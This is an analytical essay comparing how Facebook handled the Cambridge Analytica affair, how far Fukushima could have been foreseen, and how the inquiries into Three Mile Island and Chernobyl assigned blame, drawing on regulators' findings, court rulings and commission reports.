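Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007. People could log in to an app with their Facebook account and let it see some of their friends' information as well as their own, without needing the friends' consent. In a statement that Quartz printed in full, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, explained that a calendar should show friends' birthdays and an address book should show their pictures.

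About 270,000 people installed Kogan's personality quiz app, "thisisyourdigitallife". Newspapers first reported that it had collected data on 50 million people, and Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, gave Facebook's figures for the United Kingdom in the letter to Parliament that closed its investigation. Fewer than 2,000 people there had used the app, but it had collected data on at least 1 million.

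Kogan compared the quiz-takers' answers with the pages they had "liked" and built a model that estimated personality from likes, which he could then apply to their friends who had not taken the quiz. His company sold data on about 30 million American voters to SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's parent company, which matched it to voter files by name, date of birth and location.

### "Completely false"

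Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica on 16 March 2018, the day before the *Observer* and the *New York Times* published their investigations. In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, deputy general counsel Grewal (2018) wrote that Kogan had obtained the data legitimately but had "lied to us" and broken the rules by passing it on. The *Observer* then called the event one of Facebook's biggest data breaches. Grewal added an update calling that claim "completely false", arguing that nobody had hacked any system or stolen passwords and that "everyone involved gave their consent".

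Alex Stamos, Facebook's head of security, made the same argument on Twitter. He called the newspaper stories "important and powerful" but thought "breach" was the wrong word under any reasonable definition. He soon deleted the posts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump campaign consultants’ misuse of Facebook users’ data shows lax security*, he explained that he didn't know how to balance his personal beliefs with his responsibility to Facebook, and wrote that "we have collectively been too optimistic about what we build".

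Zuckerberg waited until 21 March to comment, by which time Facebook's shares had lost about $50 billion in value. He called the affair a breach of trust between Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and Facebook, and also between Facebook and its users. He said that Facebook had taken the most important steps to prevent a repeat back in 2014, when it restricted the data apps could collect about users' friends. Four days later he apologised in newspaper advertisements for not having done more about a quiz app that "leaked" data. Morris (2018) called this summary "rather mealy-mouthed" in *Mark Zuckerberg Asks For Forgiveness With A Full-Page Newspaper Ad*.

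Facebook combined two of the defences that Downer found after Fukushima. It said that somebody had broken the rules and that the company had already fixed the fault.

### Critics who agreed with Facebook

Motherboard, Vice's technology site, also refused to use the word "breach". Its editors explained in *Why We’re Not Calling the Cambridge Analytica Story a ‘Data Breach’* that Kogan had been "playing by the rules" when he collected the data, which made the story "far more troubling", and that the collection was "a feature, not a bug". The security writer Cluley, in *Cambridge Analytica controversy*, agreed that hackers had not broken in and thought it worse than a breach that Facebook was supposed to work this way. The computer scientist Christo Wilson told Callahan (2018), in *Cambridge Analytica, Facebook data collection a ‘breach of trust’ not security*, that "this is how it was built".

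Facebook had good reason to reject the word "breach", since a company that has been hacked looks careless. But a hacked company also gets some sympathy, and it can fix the security flaw. By insisting that no one had broken in, Facebook drew attention to the data it had let people take. Its claim that users had consented made this worse, because it was true only of the people who installed the app. They were about one in 185 of those whose data Kogan collected, according to the figures Facebook's critics had at the time.

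Motherboard overstated its case in saying that Facebook sells the data it collects. Facebook mostly sells advertisers the chance to reach people it selects using that data. The company, renamed Meta in 2021, still makes this distinction in court.

Facebook's account explains how the data reached Cambridge Analytica, but even if Kogan had kept every promise, a stranger would still have held data on tens of millions of people who had never heard of him. Some of Cambridge Analytica's defenders ended up supporting the critics on this point. In *Cambridge Analytica Was Doing Marketing, Not Black Magic*, Brown (2018) argued that the firm had at worst used data in a way that Facebook had allowed until a few years earlier. He compared it with Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which people had admired for targeting voters through their friends. The comparison isn't exact, because people who installed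 a campaign's app knew they were helping a campaign, while Kogan presented his quiz as research, though this made little difference to their friends. If the comparison holds, it is a fair defence of Cambridge Analytica, but it also means that Kogan's data collection was typical of the platform.

### Whether Facebook enforced its rules

Facebook could answer that its rules were part of the design. Developers got the data on condition that they didn't pass it on, so Kogan did not use the platform as Facebook intended. That is a good answer if Facebook seriously tried to enforce the condition, but there is a lot of evidence that it didn't.

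The law professor Bambauer points out in *Cambridge Analytica and the Meaning of Privacy Harm* that Kogan's terms of service reserved the right to sell and license the data. Those terms violated Facebook's rules for developers, as anyone at Facebook who had read them could have seen. The FTC (2019), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that Facebook generally didn't screen developers before giving them access and that it punished violations inconsistently, often depending on whether it was making money from the developer.

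Facebook had a specific warning about Kogan in May 2014, when it refused his request for wider access to user data because the request would have broken its terms. But it left his app running through the grace period it gave existing apps. His company signed its contract with SCL around 4 June, about a month after his request, and continued collecting user data.

Facebook learned from the *Guardian* in December 2015 that Aleksandr Kogan had passed on data collected through his app. It removed the app and demanded proof that everyone had deleted the data, but Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, signed SCL's formal certificate of deletion only in April 2017. Facebook did not tell the public until March 2018.

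The 2014 fix was also less complete than Zuckerberg's statement implied. Developers with existing apps could keep collecting friends' data until April 2015, and the FTC alleged that Facebook continued sharing such data with apps until at least June 2018, three months after he spoke. His claim may still have been true of new apps like Kogan's.

Cluley doubted that Facebook could have physically stopped a developer from copying data to someone else. He is probably right, but this supports the critics' argument. If a company can't enforce a rule after handing over the data, the decision that matters is whether to hand it over.

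### What regulators and courts did

| Case | Amount | Complaint | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data regulator, 2018 | £500,000 | Unfair use of data and weak safeguards | Settlement on appeal in 2019, no admission |
| FTC, 2019 | $5 billion | Deceiving users about their control over their data | Settlement with a 20-year order |
| US securities regulator, 2019 | $100 million | Misleading investors about misuse of data | Settlement, nothing admitted or denied |
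| Users' class action, 2022 | $725 million | Sharing data without consent | Settlement, no admission |
| Shareholders v. directors, 2025 | $190 million | Failing to stop privacy violations | Settlement after one day of testimony |
| Group of US states, 2026 | About $459 million | Remaining state claims | Part of a larger settlement, no admission |
| New Mexico, 2026 | $25 billion | Misleading the public | Trial and judgment, which Meta will appeal |

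The British fine was the legal maximum, but Facebook's 2018 revenue was $55.8 billion, so it took in that much about every six minutes. The grounds for the fine matter more than its size. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that the ICO relied partly on the duty to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to protect data, so in the regulator's view Facebook had failed at security even though nobody had broken in. ITPro's *Facebook agrees to pay £500,000 ICO fine* reports that Facebook appealed, arguing that there was "no evidence" that Kogan had improperly shared British users' data. The ICO's final letter largely supports Facebook on that point, since the data Kogan gave SCL concerned American voters. But the ICO had also based its case on the risk to the million British people whose data he had collected.

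The FTC's case was mostly about privacy settings. In 2012 Facebook had settled an earlier case by agreeing not to mislead people about privacy. The FTC alleged that a few months later Facebook removed a warning from its main privacy page that friends' apps could see a user's information. Even people who chose the strictest settings there kept sharing data with those apps unless they found a separate page and opted out. Grewal had written that Kogan got information only on friends whose privacy settings allowed it. This was accurate, but the FTC complaint quoted by Courthouse News Service alleges that Facebook's settings allowed it by default.

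The FTC also took action against Kogan, Nix and Cambridge Analytica for deceiving the people whose data they took, so it accepted part of Facebook's account. Its order against Facebook created an independent privacy committee on the company's board and required Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter, with criminal penalties for a false certificate. The commission approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, objected that it made "no meaningful changes to the company's structure or financial incentives", according to ProgramBusiness' *Facebook Agrees to Pay $5 Billion in FTC Settlement*. He was wrong about the structure if the committee counts as a meaningful change, but he was right that Facebook still earned its money from targeted advertising.

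The SEC used Facebook's own account against it. If Kogan had violated the rules, as Facebook maintained, then Facebook had known since 2015 that a developer had misused its data. But for more than two years it told investors only that such misuse "may" happen, according to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019). The SEC also alleged that Facebook told reporters investigating Cambridge Analytica that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing.

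Facebook's shareholders objected to the FTC penalty for a different reason, claiming that the directors overpaid to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability (Insurance Journal, 2025). They wanted at least $7 billion and settled for $190 million, less than 3% of that. Insurers are paying the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), which reported a Delaware court's approval of the deal in April 2026.

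Of the cases in the table, only New Mexico's went through a full trial, and it produced the strongest evidence for the critics. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*, a jury found nearly 43.9 million violations of the state's consumer law in September 2026. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, though the law would have allowed $219.5 billion. He relied heavily on internal messages from Zuckerberg, who wrote in one that people "probably don't understand their current privacy settings". If the chief executive knew this, the company can't easily blame users' confusion on one dishonest researcher.

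The judgment isn't final. The case also covered what Meta told the public about misinformation and hate speech, so Cambridge Analytica accounts for only part of the sum. Geo News' *Meta fined $25 billion over privacy scandal* (2026) reports Meta's defence that New Mexico did not prove any consumers were harmed.

### Whether anyone was harmed

Bambauer, whose own data was in Kogan's collection, made a fuller version of that argument. She writes that almost everything he got about app users' friends was already public, apart from their birthdays and current cities, so he could in theory have copied it from the open web. She also concedes that Facebook's notice was flawed, since it asked app users for "lists of friends" without mentioning the friends' profiles. Her account of the data is hard to reconcile with the FTC's allegation that developers could get information from people with restrictive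 settings, though the FTC was describing apps in general.

Many people cared more about the election than about personal data such as birthdays. Cambridge Analytica claimed to hold over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, and the *Guardian* wrote of turning Facebook profiles into "a unique political weapon". Brown quotes the political scientist Eitan Hersh, who dismissed every claim, by the firm or anyone else, about its psychological profiling.

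The ICO later reviewed 700 terabytes of data and over 300,000 documents and found that SCL had mostly used standard, freely available software. SCL's models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. SCL's staff doubted the models and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The ICO thought the claim about 5,000 pieces of data may have been exaggerated.

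None of this proves the profiling had no effect. The ICO suspected that somebody had used Kogan's data in the 2016 presidential campaign but couldn't determine whether any particular advertisement had drawn on it. About 78,000 votes in three states decided that election, so an effect too small to measure could have mattered, but so could almost everything else either campaign did.

The doubts hurt the advocates in October 2020, when the ICO's letter became public. The ICO had found that SCL and Cambridge Analytica took no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave. Supporters of Brexit treated this as proof that there had been no wrongdoing at all. Byline Times (2020) replied that informed critics had never made the allegation. That is too generous to the critics, because people had suggested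 it and Parliament had asked about it. But the letter did not clear Facebook. In it, the ICO confirmed how the app had collected friends' data and that Facebook had left the app running.

Advocates were partly responsible for weakening their own case, because they repeated Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch that it could change votes. Making the firm sound frightening also advertised it. Brown thought the Trump connection made the story big news, and without it the public might have ignored Kogan's quiz. None of the regulators' cases against Facebook required proof that an advertisement had changed a vote. Critics who focused only on how Facebook gave away friends' data had nothing to retract in 2020, though fewer people would probably have listened to them in 2018.

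## Whether Fukushima could have been foreseen

Two days after the tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Masataka Shimizu, president of the plant's operator, TEPCO, said the wave had gone far beyond what the company had assumed. The Japanese word for this is *soteigai*, "beyond assumptions". Officials and engineers used it too, and much of the later argument was over whether it described the accident or excused it.

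### What "beyond assumptions" means

For engineers, an assumption (*sotei*) is much the same as a design basis, and any event that exceeds it is *soteigai*, or "beyond assumptions". An event can be *soteigai* whether or not anyone knew it was possible. If a town builds a bridge for 40-tonne lorries, a 60-tonne lorry is *soteigai* even if everyone in town has seen one.

In public the word came to mean that nobody could have seen the event coming. Tomio Kinoshita, an emeritus professor at Kyoto University, tried to clear up the confusion in Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Assumptions & the Unforeseen* (2012). He complained that journalists expected assumptions to match reality and treated every wrong one as incompetence or negligence. He then listed five reasons why an event might lie outside a designer's assumptions:

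| Reason for leaving the event out | Kinoshita's example |
|---|---|
| It was extremely unlikely | A meteorite hitting a reactor |
| Most experts thought it unlikely, but a minority disagreed | A magnitude 9 earthquake with a tsunami over 10 metres |
| Preparing for it cost too much | Power companies doing no more than expert bodies advised |
| Overconfidence | A long loss of all power |
| Nobody noticed the possibility | Japanese companies relying too much on the reactor's American designer |

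Only the first and last of these fit the public meaning. Kinoshita put the tsunami mostly under the second and partly under the third, and the loss of power that led to the meltdowns under the fourth. Government guidelines had told plants not to plan for a long blackout, on the assumption that someone would repair the power lines or the emergency supply within eight hours. Although he was defending engineers, he wanted the government and the power companies to stop using the word as an excuse.

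The people who called the disaster unforeseeable still had a case, and *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), a study by two of their critics, contains many of the facts that support it. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake surprised seismologists as well as power companies. Two months earlier, a government research body had repeated its forecast of a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within thirty years in the sea off Miyagi, where the earthquake began. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 180 times as much energy as one of magnitude 7.5. TEPCO had also gone further than the law required. Its licence assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and in 2002 it voluntarily raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), never asked for more, and in February 2011 it allowed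 the oldest reactor to run for another ten years.

Kinoshita adds that the evidence for giant waves came partly from documents more than 1,000 years old, whose accuracy nobody could check. Companies that had to build for every warning from a minority of researchers would face enormous costs, and most of the predicted disasters would never happen.

### What TEPCO had calculated

TEPCO's position was weak because it had already produced an estimate close to the real wave. In 2002 a government earthquake panel judged that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, which runs past Fukushima. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that such an earthquake would produce a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The company also modelled a repeat of an earthquake in the year 869, which had left layers of sand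 far inland, and got a tsunami of about 9 metres.

In July 2008 Sakae Muto, deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers whether the 15.7-metre estimate was appropriate. He ordered no protective work in the meantime. On 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO told NISA about its simulations. The company later explained that it had not been convinced they were reliable.

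The simulation matched the real wave partly by luck, since the simulated earthquake was much smaller than the one that struck. Defenders of TEPCO can therefore say that nobody predicted this tsunami, but the backup generators needed protection from water 15 metres above the sea, whatever kind of earthquake caused it.

Acton and Hibbs thought TEPCO should have acted on the evidence of past tsunamis even without the simulations. Geologists had concluded that giant waves reached the region about once every 1,000 years. At that rate, a plant has about a 4% chance of being hit in its first 40 years. International practice was to protect reactors against events that happen once in 10,000 years, which have a 0.4% chance of occurring in the same period. The geologists' evidence came mostly from the coast around Miyagi, to the north, so the figure for Fukushima is less certain.

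A flood at the Blayais nuclear plant in 1999 had already led European countries to improve their defences, and Japanese companies knew about it. TEPCO could have moved generators and batteries uphill or put them in watertight rooms. At Tokai-2, a plant about 100 miles south of Fukushima, another company had built a wall around two pits that held seawater pumps. Workers had sealed the pipe openings in one pit but hadn't finished the other. The tsunami flooded the unfinished pit and stopped a pump that cooled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept running.

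Acton and Hibbs write that better methods "might" have predicted a tsunami as large as the one that hit the plant. They are more confident that the plant would have survived with state-of-the-art protection. TEPCO eventually gave up most of its defence, and in October 2012 its internal reform task force conceded that the company could have taken precautions but hadn't, partly because managers feared that new safety measures would alarm the public and help anti-nuclear campaigners.

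### Two inquiries, two verdicts

Several groups investigated the accident. A private inquiry run by a think tank couldn't interview TEPCO's executives or staff because the company never cooperated, according to Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. Parliament gave its own commission, NAIIC, the power to demand documents and to ask parliament to use its investigative powers if anyone refused. NAIIC was the first independent commission the Japanese parliament had set up. Its ten members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor and the head of the chamber of commerce in Okuma, one of the towns next to the plant. They interviewed 1,167 people and held more than 900 hours of hearings.

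In the opening message of *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published by the National Diet of Japan in July 2012, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster – that could and should have been foreseen and prevented". The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that since 2006 both TEPCO and the regulators had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site, ten metres, could cut off all power, but had not prepared for one. This finding did not depend on any forecast of how big a wave would come.

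The commission also thought the earthquake might have damaged the oldest reactor before the water arrived, and accused TEPCO of blaming the tsunami too quickly. This claim was weaker, since Japan's new nuclear regulator investigated in 2014 and attributed the loss of power there to the tsunami.

In May 2011 the cabinet had appointed a separate body, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which interviewed 772 people and published its final report less than three weeks after the commission's. The committee devoted a section to "beyond assumptions". Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) distinguishes events that the best science couldn't predict from events that planners excluded because they seemed unlikely and money was limited. It concludes that the tsunami was clearly of the second kind.

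The committee assigned blame less harshly than the commission did. It found the government's decisions about tsunami planning "reasonable to a certain extent" by administrative standards, and it criticised TEPCO for lacking "a sense of urgency and imagination". But it concluded that nobody would learn anything useful if the government simply said it had made no mistakes. It recommended preparing for disasters that could devastate a wide area, however improbable they were. Planners cannot follow that advice literally, because it would mean preparing for Kinoshita's meteorite, but they can tell the public which disasters they have excluded and revise the list when new evidence appears.

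By the end of July 2012, neither official inquiry had accepted that the tsunami was unforeseeable, but the two disagreed about how much fault that implied.

### "Made in Japan"

In his message in the English edition, Kurokawa also called the disaster "Made in Japan". He traced its fundamental causes to Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same.

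The economist Nobuo Ikeda's *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?* points out that the phrase "Made in Japan" doesn't appear in the Japanese edition. The Japanese message attributes the accident to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and connects this with decades of one-party rule and with lifetime employment. Regulatory capture happens in many countries. Ikeda objected that if the cause was the Japanese character, people would conclude that nuclear plants everywhere else were safe. He did not want to help anti-nuclear campaigners, since he thought the government had evacuated far too many people, but he called TEPCO's failure to prepare for a tsunami gross negligence.

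Another critic, the political scientist Gerald Curtis, objected in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture lets individuals escape responsibility. That criticism doesn't apply to the commission's full report, which singles out people and organisations. But many foreign readers saw only the English summary, which opens with the chairman's message.

Japanese culture is also a poor explanation of the accident, because other Japanese companies took precautions that the owner of Fukushima Daiichi did not. The owners of Tokai-2 built a wall. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, stood nearly 15 metres above the sea and shut down safely.

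Officials and companies abroad had begun to separate Fukushima from their own reactors long before the preface appeared. *Revealed* (Edwards 2011), the *Guardian* story that Downer cites, drew on more than 80 e-mails that the British government released under freedom of information law. On 13 March 2011, two days after the tsunami, an official at the business department wrote to nuclear companies, including EDF, Areva and Westinghouse, that the accident could "set the nuclear industry back globally". The official wanted to stop opponents gaining ground and wrote, "We need to occupy the territory and hold it." Companies could send comments for use in ministers' briefings and government statements, so that everyone worked "from the same material".

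The same official claimed that "the reactor has been protected", but two major explosions at the plant followed. The official also told Areva, "We need to quash any stories trying to compare this to Chernobyl". A month later, the Japanese authorities raised the accident to level seven on the international scale, the same level as Chernobyl. The comparison was only partly right, because Japan estimated that Fukushima had released about 15% as much radiation. But the official chose the message on 13 March, with no way of knowing this.

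The government replied that it was right to share information with companies that ran nuclear sites, and that it had asked the chief nuclear inspector for an evidence-based report. A source in the energy department called the writer a junior official whose views hadn't affected ministers. That doesn't explain why the government's office for nuclear development invited companies in April to discuss a "joint communications and engagement strategy" for keeping public confidence in nuclear power. The e-mails don't show that this planning changed many minds, and Edwards cites polls showing that British support for nuclear power had fallen.

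### What the courts decided

State prosecutors declined to charge anyone at TEPCO, but a panel of citizens forced a trial. Court-appointed lawyers acted as prosecutors and charged three former executives, including Muto and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, with negligence over 44 deaths. The dead were mostly sick and elderly people who had to leave hospitals and care homes, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. TEPCO shareholders also sued former executives on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to TEPCO.

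| Date | Court | Case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal | Acquitted all three |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Evacuees v. the state | Found the state not liable |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders | Ordered four executives to pay 13 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Criminal | Upheld the acquittals |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Criminal | Made two acquittals final; Katsumata had died |
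| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Shareholders | Overturned the award |

Johnston (2022) reported in *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company* that the 2022 ruling, which awarded about $90 billion, was the first to order former TEPCO managers to pay. No executive could have paid that sum, so the ruling mattered mainly as a judgment about fault. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) quotes the court as finding that the 2002 assessment had "considerable scientific reliability" because the country's leading experts had compiled it. The judges called Muto's decision to wait for the engineers' society "unforgivable" and extremely irrational. They also thought watertight doors and rooms could have prevented the accident.

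Three years later, the Tokyo High Court accepted much of the same history but reached the opposite result. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Judge Toshikazu Kino said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment but that it didn't oblige the company to start building defences quickly. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court found long-term predictions were not "pressing data" requiring immediate action. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, which reviewed the cases in March 2026, lists no later ruling.

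### Why courts and parliament disagreed

The commission judged a system over several decades. NISA's failure to review TEPCO's work, the researchers' warnings and the company's calculations all counted towards its finding that someone should have foreseen the accident. A criminal court has to ask what one person knew at a given time, what he had a duty to do about it, and whether doing it would have saved the people who died. Several organisations can together know enough to prevent a disaster without any one executive being guilty of a crime.

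The precaution at issue also matters. In the criminal trial, the prosecution's case depended on whether the executives should have shut the plant until it was safe. The judges wanted strong evidence of danger before they would impose such a burdensome duty. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the Supreme Court decision, the Japanese law professor Maeda (2025) considers the acquittals unsurprising because Japanese courts have long weighed whether a defendant could foresee the harm together with what avoiding it would have required.

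Different standards of proof explain part of the disagreement. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* notes that civil plaintiffs in Japan have a lighter burden of proof than prosecutors. But the two civil courts applied the same standard to the same executives and still disagreed, mainly about how reliable a forecast must be before a company has to spend money on it.

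The High Court's answer is a better argument against shutting the plant down than against taking cheaper precautions. The 2002 assessment put the chance of a large tsunami earthquake on any one stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years. Even if there was only one chance in ten that the assessment was right and that the resulting wave would flood the plant, losses of 13 trillion yen would make the expected loss almost 80 billion yen, probably enough to pay for watertight doors and generators on higher ground. The 13 trillion figure dates from after the accident, but TEPCO didn't need an exact figure to know that a meltdown would be ruinous. Waiting for the engineers' society was a defensible reason not to close the plant, but a poor reason to leave the generators where they were.

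In the suits against the state, the Supreme Court held in 2022 that even if the government had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would probably have built a wall designed for the predicted wave, and the real one was much larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges, Mamoru Miura, dissented, arguing that watertight buildings should have been part of the protection. Later courts followed the majority. In *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024), the Tokyo High Court ruled that the state was not liable for ignoring the 2002 assessment, without needing to decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The pumps that survived at Tokai-2 are evidence for Miura's view, though they faced a lower wave.

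TEPCO still has to pay evacuees, because Japan's compensation law generally makes a nuclear operator liable whether or not it was at fault. Rulings against the company therefore don't show that it should have foreseen the tsunami. TEPCO settled with one group of evacuees in August 2026, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that the company lost another court case that October and that more than 22,600 people were still displaced.

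Many evacuees also want a court to find the state at fault. The Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine of their suits in January 2026, and on 2 September the Osaka District Court rejected another claim against the government. In Kobe Shimbun's *原発賠償関西訴訟、国の責任またも認めず* (2026), plaintiffs call the Osaka ruling "the suicide of the judiciary".

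## Whether inquiries settle who is to blame

When a company and its critics can't agree about an accident, governments often appoint an official inquiry to decide. An inquiry can collect evidence that neither side would volunteer, and both sides may quote its report for years. But inquiries also make mistakes, and people are more likely to believe a mistake in an official report than one in a press release. In 1986 an international group of nuclear experts put most of the blame for the Chernobyl disaster on the reactor's operators. Six years later it had to withdraw several of its accusations. The 1979 American inquiry into Three Mile Island gave an account of who was to blame that has held up much better.

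### The Kemeny Commission

Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter set up a commission of twelve people, none of them full-time officials of the executive branch, and gave it about six months to report. Its chairman, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The other members included the governor of Arizona, the head of the steelworkers' union, a sociologist, a nuclear engineer, and Anne Trunk, who lived in the town next to the plant. In May, Congress let the commission issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Its staff, which grew to more than 60, took more than 150 formal statements from witnesses and reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages of documents.

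In its report *The Need for Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed with the reactor's manufacturer that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But the commissioners didn't think the operators' action was the fundamental cause, because it didn't explain why trained people had turned the cooling off.

Their answer began with training. The utility was legally responsible for training its operators but hired Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, to do part of it. The manufacturer's instructors didn't know the plant's exact procedures, and their simulator couldn't reproduce what happened on 28 March. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve didn't say that the reactor would keep losing water until somebody closed the backup valve. Babcock & Wilcox had also failed to pass on its engineers'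 warning after the similar event at Davis-Besse. More than 100 alarms went off in the control room in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

The commissioners were just as critical of the NRC. It required licence applicants to analyse only accidents in which one thing failed, so operators never trained for two independent failures at once. The utility tended to treat a pass in the NRC's routine examination as proof of good training. The NRC could also label a problem that affected many plants "generic", and then no single plant had to solve it before getting a licence.

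The commissioners concluded that so many deficiencies made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable". Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable even at well-run plants, whereas the commission was describing faults that the industry could correct. But the commission added that another serious accident could happen even if everyone adopted its recommendations.

### What each side took from it

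The best-known line in the commission's report on Three Mile Island was that the fundamental problems were "people-related problems and not equipment problems". Physics Today headlined its article *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, which a reader could easily take to mean careless operators. The commissioners meant the whole "system" that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants. But they also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, a finding that was useful to its manufacturers.

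In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader says the industry was relieved that the commission hadn't called for a halt to new plants. He quotes one industry representative's summary as "Proceed, but proceed with caution". He adds that critics of nuclear power found support for what they had been saying for years.

Nader was disappointed. He says the transcripts show that a majority of commissioners generally favoured a pause in construction but couldn't agree on the conditions, and he blames Kemeny for not brokering a compromise. The commission instead recommended that the NRC review each new plant's safety improvements, management and emergency plans before licensing it. The record of a U.S. congressional hearing on the report also lists supplemental views from six of the twelve commissioners together and from individual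 members.

Nader also objected to separating people from equipment, because some machines put an unrealistic burden on the people who run them. The commission's own evidence about the control room supports him. A panel that sounds 100 alarms at once is a fault in the equipment, but the commission classified it under human factors.

Both sides could quote the report because it answered only some of the questions in dispute. The commission settled most of the argument about who was to blame for the accident, but declined to say whether the country should keep building reactors, which it considered a political decision. The industry and its critics most needed to know whether Three Mile Island was isolated or typical. Having studied one accident at one plant, the commission extended its conclusions to the industry only "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical".

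### The Soviet account in Vienna

On 26 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine could still power some of the cooling pumps as it slowed down, when an uncontrolled power surge destroyed the reactor. Four months later a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to foreign experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The delegation's report, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), attributed the accident to an unlikely coincidence of rule violations by the staff and by those who had authorised the test.

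On the first morning, the British delegate Gittus recorded in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting* that the IAEA was not asking delegates to endorse anything. Instead, its secretariat and its safety advisory group, INSAG, would write a factual report. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, usually called INSAG-1, appeared in September 1986. The agency describes it as an "agreed report", which the Soviet experts had helped to prepare. The Soviet state had designed, built, run and regulated the reactor, so in effect a party that could be blamed for the accident had helped to write the report on it.

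The advisory group had almost no way to check what it heard. It had the Soviet delegation's description of the reactor and a computer model that the delegation had fitted to sparse and inaccurate readings from the plant. The group found the delegation's explanation plausible and didn't try to develop another. It did warn that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail. The foreword that the IAEA sent to its governing board was more confident, calling the report "a solid basis for action".

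Western defenders of nuclear power told the public that their reactors were different, but Nuclear Engineering International notes that they also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. Either explanation let them treat the accident as irrelevant to Western plants, so they had little reason to ask which was right.

### What changed by 1992

In November 1992 the advisory group published a revision, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7). It drew on six years of analysis and on reports by two Soviet committees, one of which had found that the reactor fell well short of Soviet safety standards when it was designed.

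The Soviet delegation had admitted one dangerous feature in 1986. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons so that they can split more atoms, while the cooling water absorbs some of them. If the water boils away, more neutrons are left to split atoms, so the reaction speeds up and boils more water. In most Western reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so losing it slows the reaction. According to the RBMK's design documents, extra steam would slow the reaction. But later calculations for a reactor that had been running for some time showed that losing all the water would add four to five times the reactivity needed for a chain reaction to grow too fast for any control rod to stop.

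Other effects, such as hotter fuel absorbing more neutrons, kept this feature in check at normal power, but not at the low power of the test, when nearly all the control rods were out.

The delegation had not mentioned a fault in the control rods. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons, with a long piece of graphite hanging below it. When operators raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. In an emergency shutdown all the rods went down together, and the graphite pushed this water out before the absorber reached the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, so at a steady speed the graphite would have taken about three seconds to push the water out. During that time, the shutdown could speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core.

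Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the fault in the RBMK design in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and said he would change the design, but he didn't. Nobody adopted the precautions he had recommended in the meantime. People in the industry apparently thought the conditions that made the fault dangerous would never occur, but they occurred at Chernobyl "in almost every detail".

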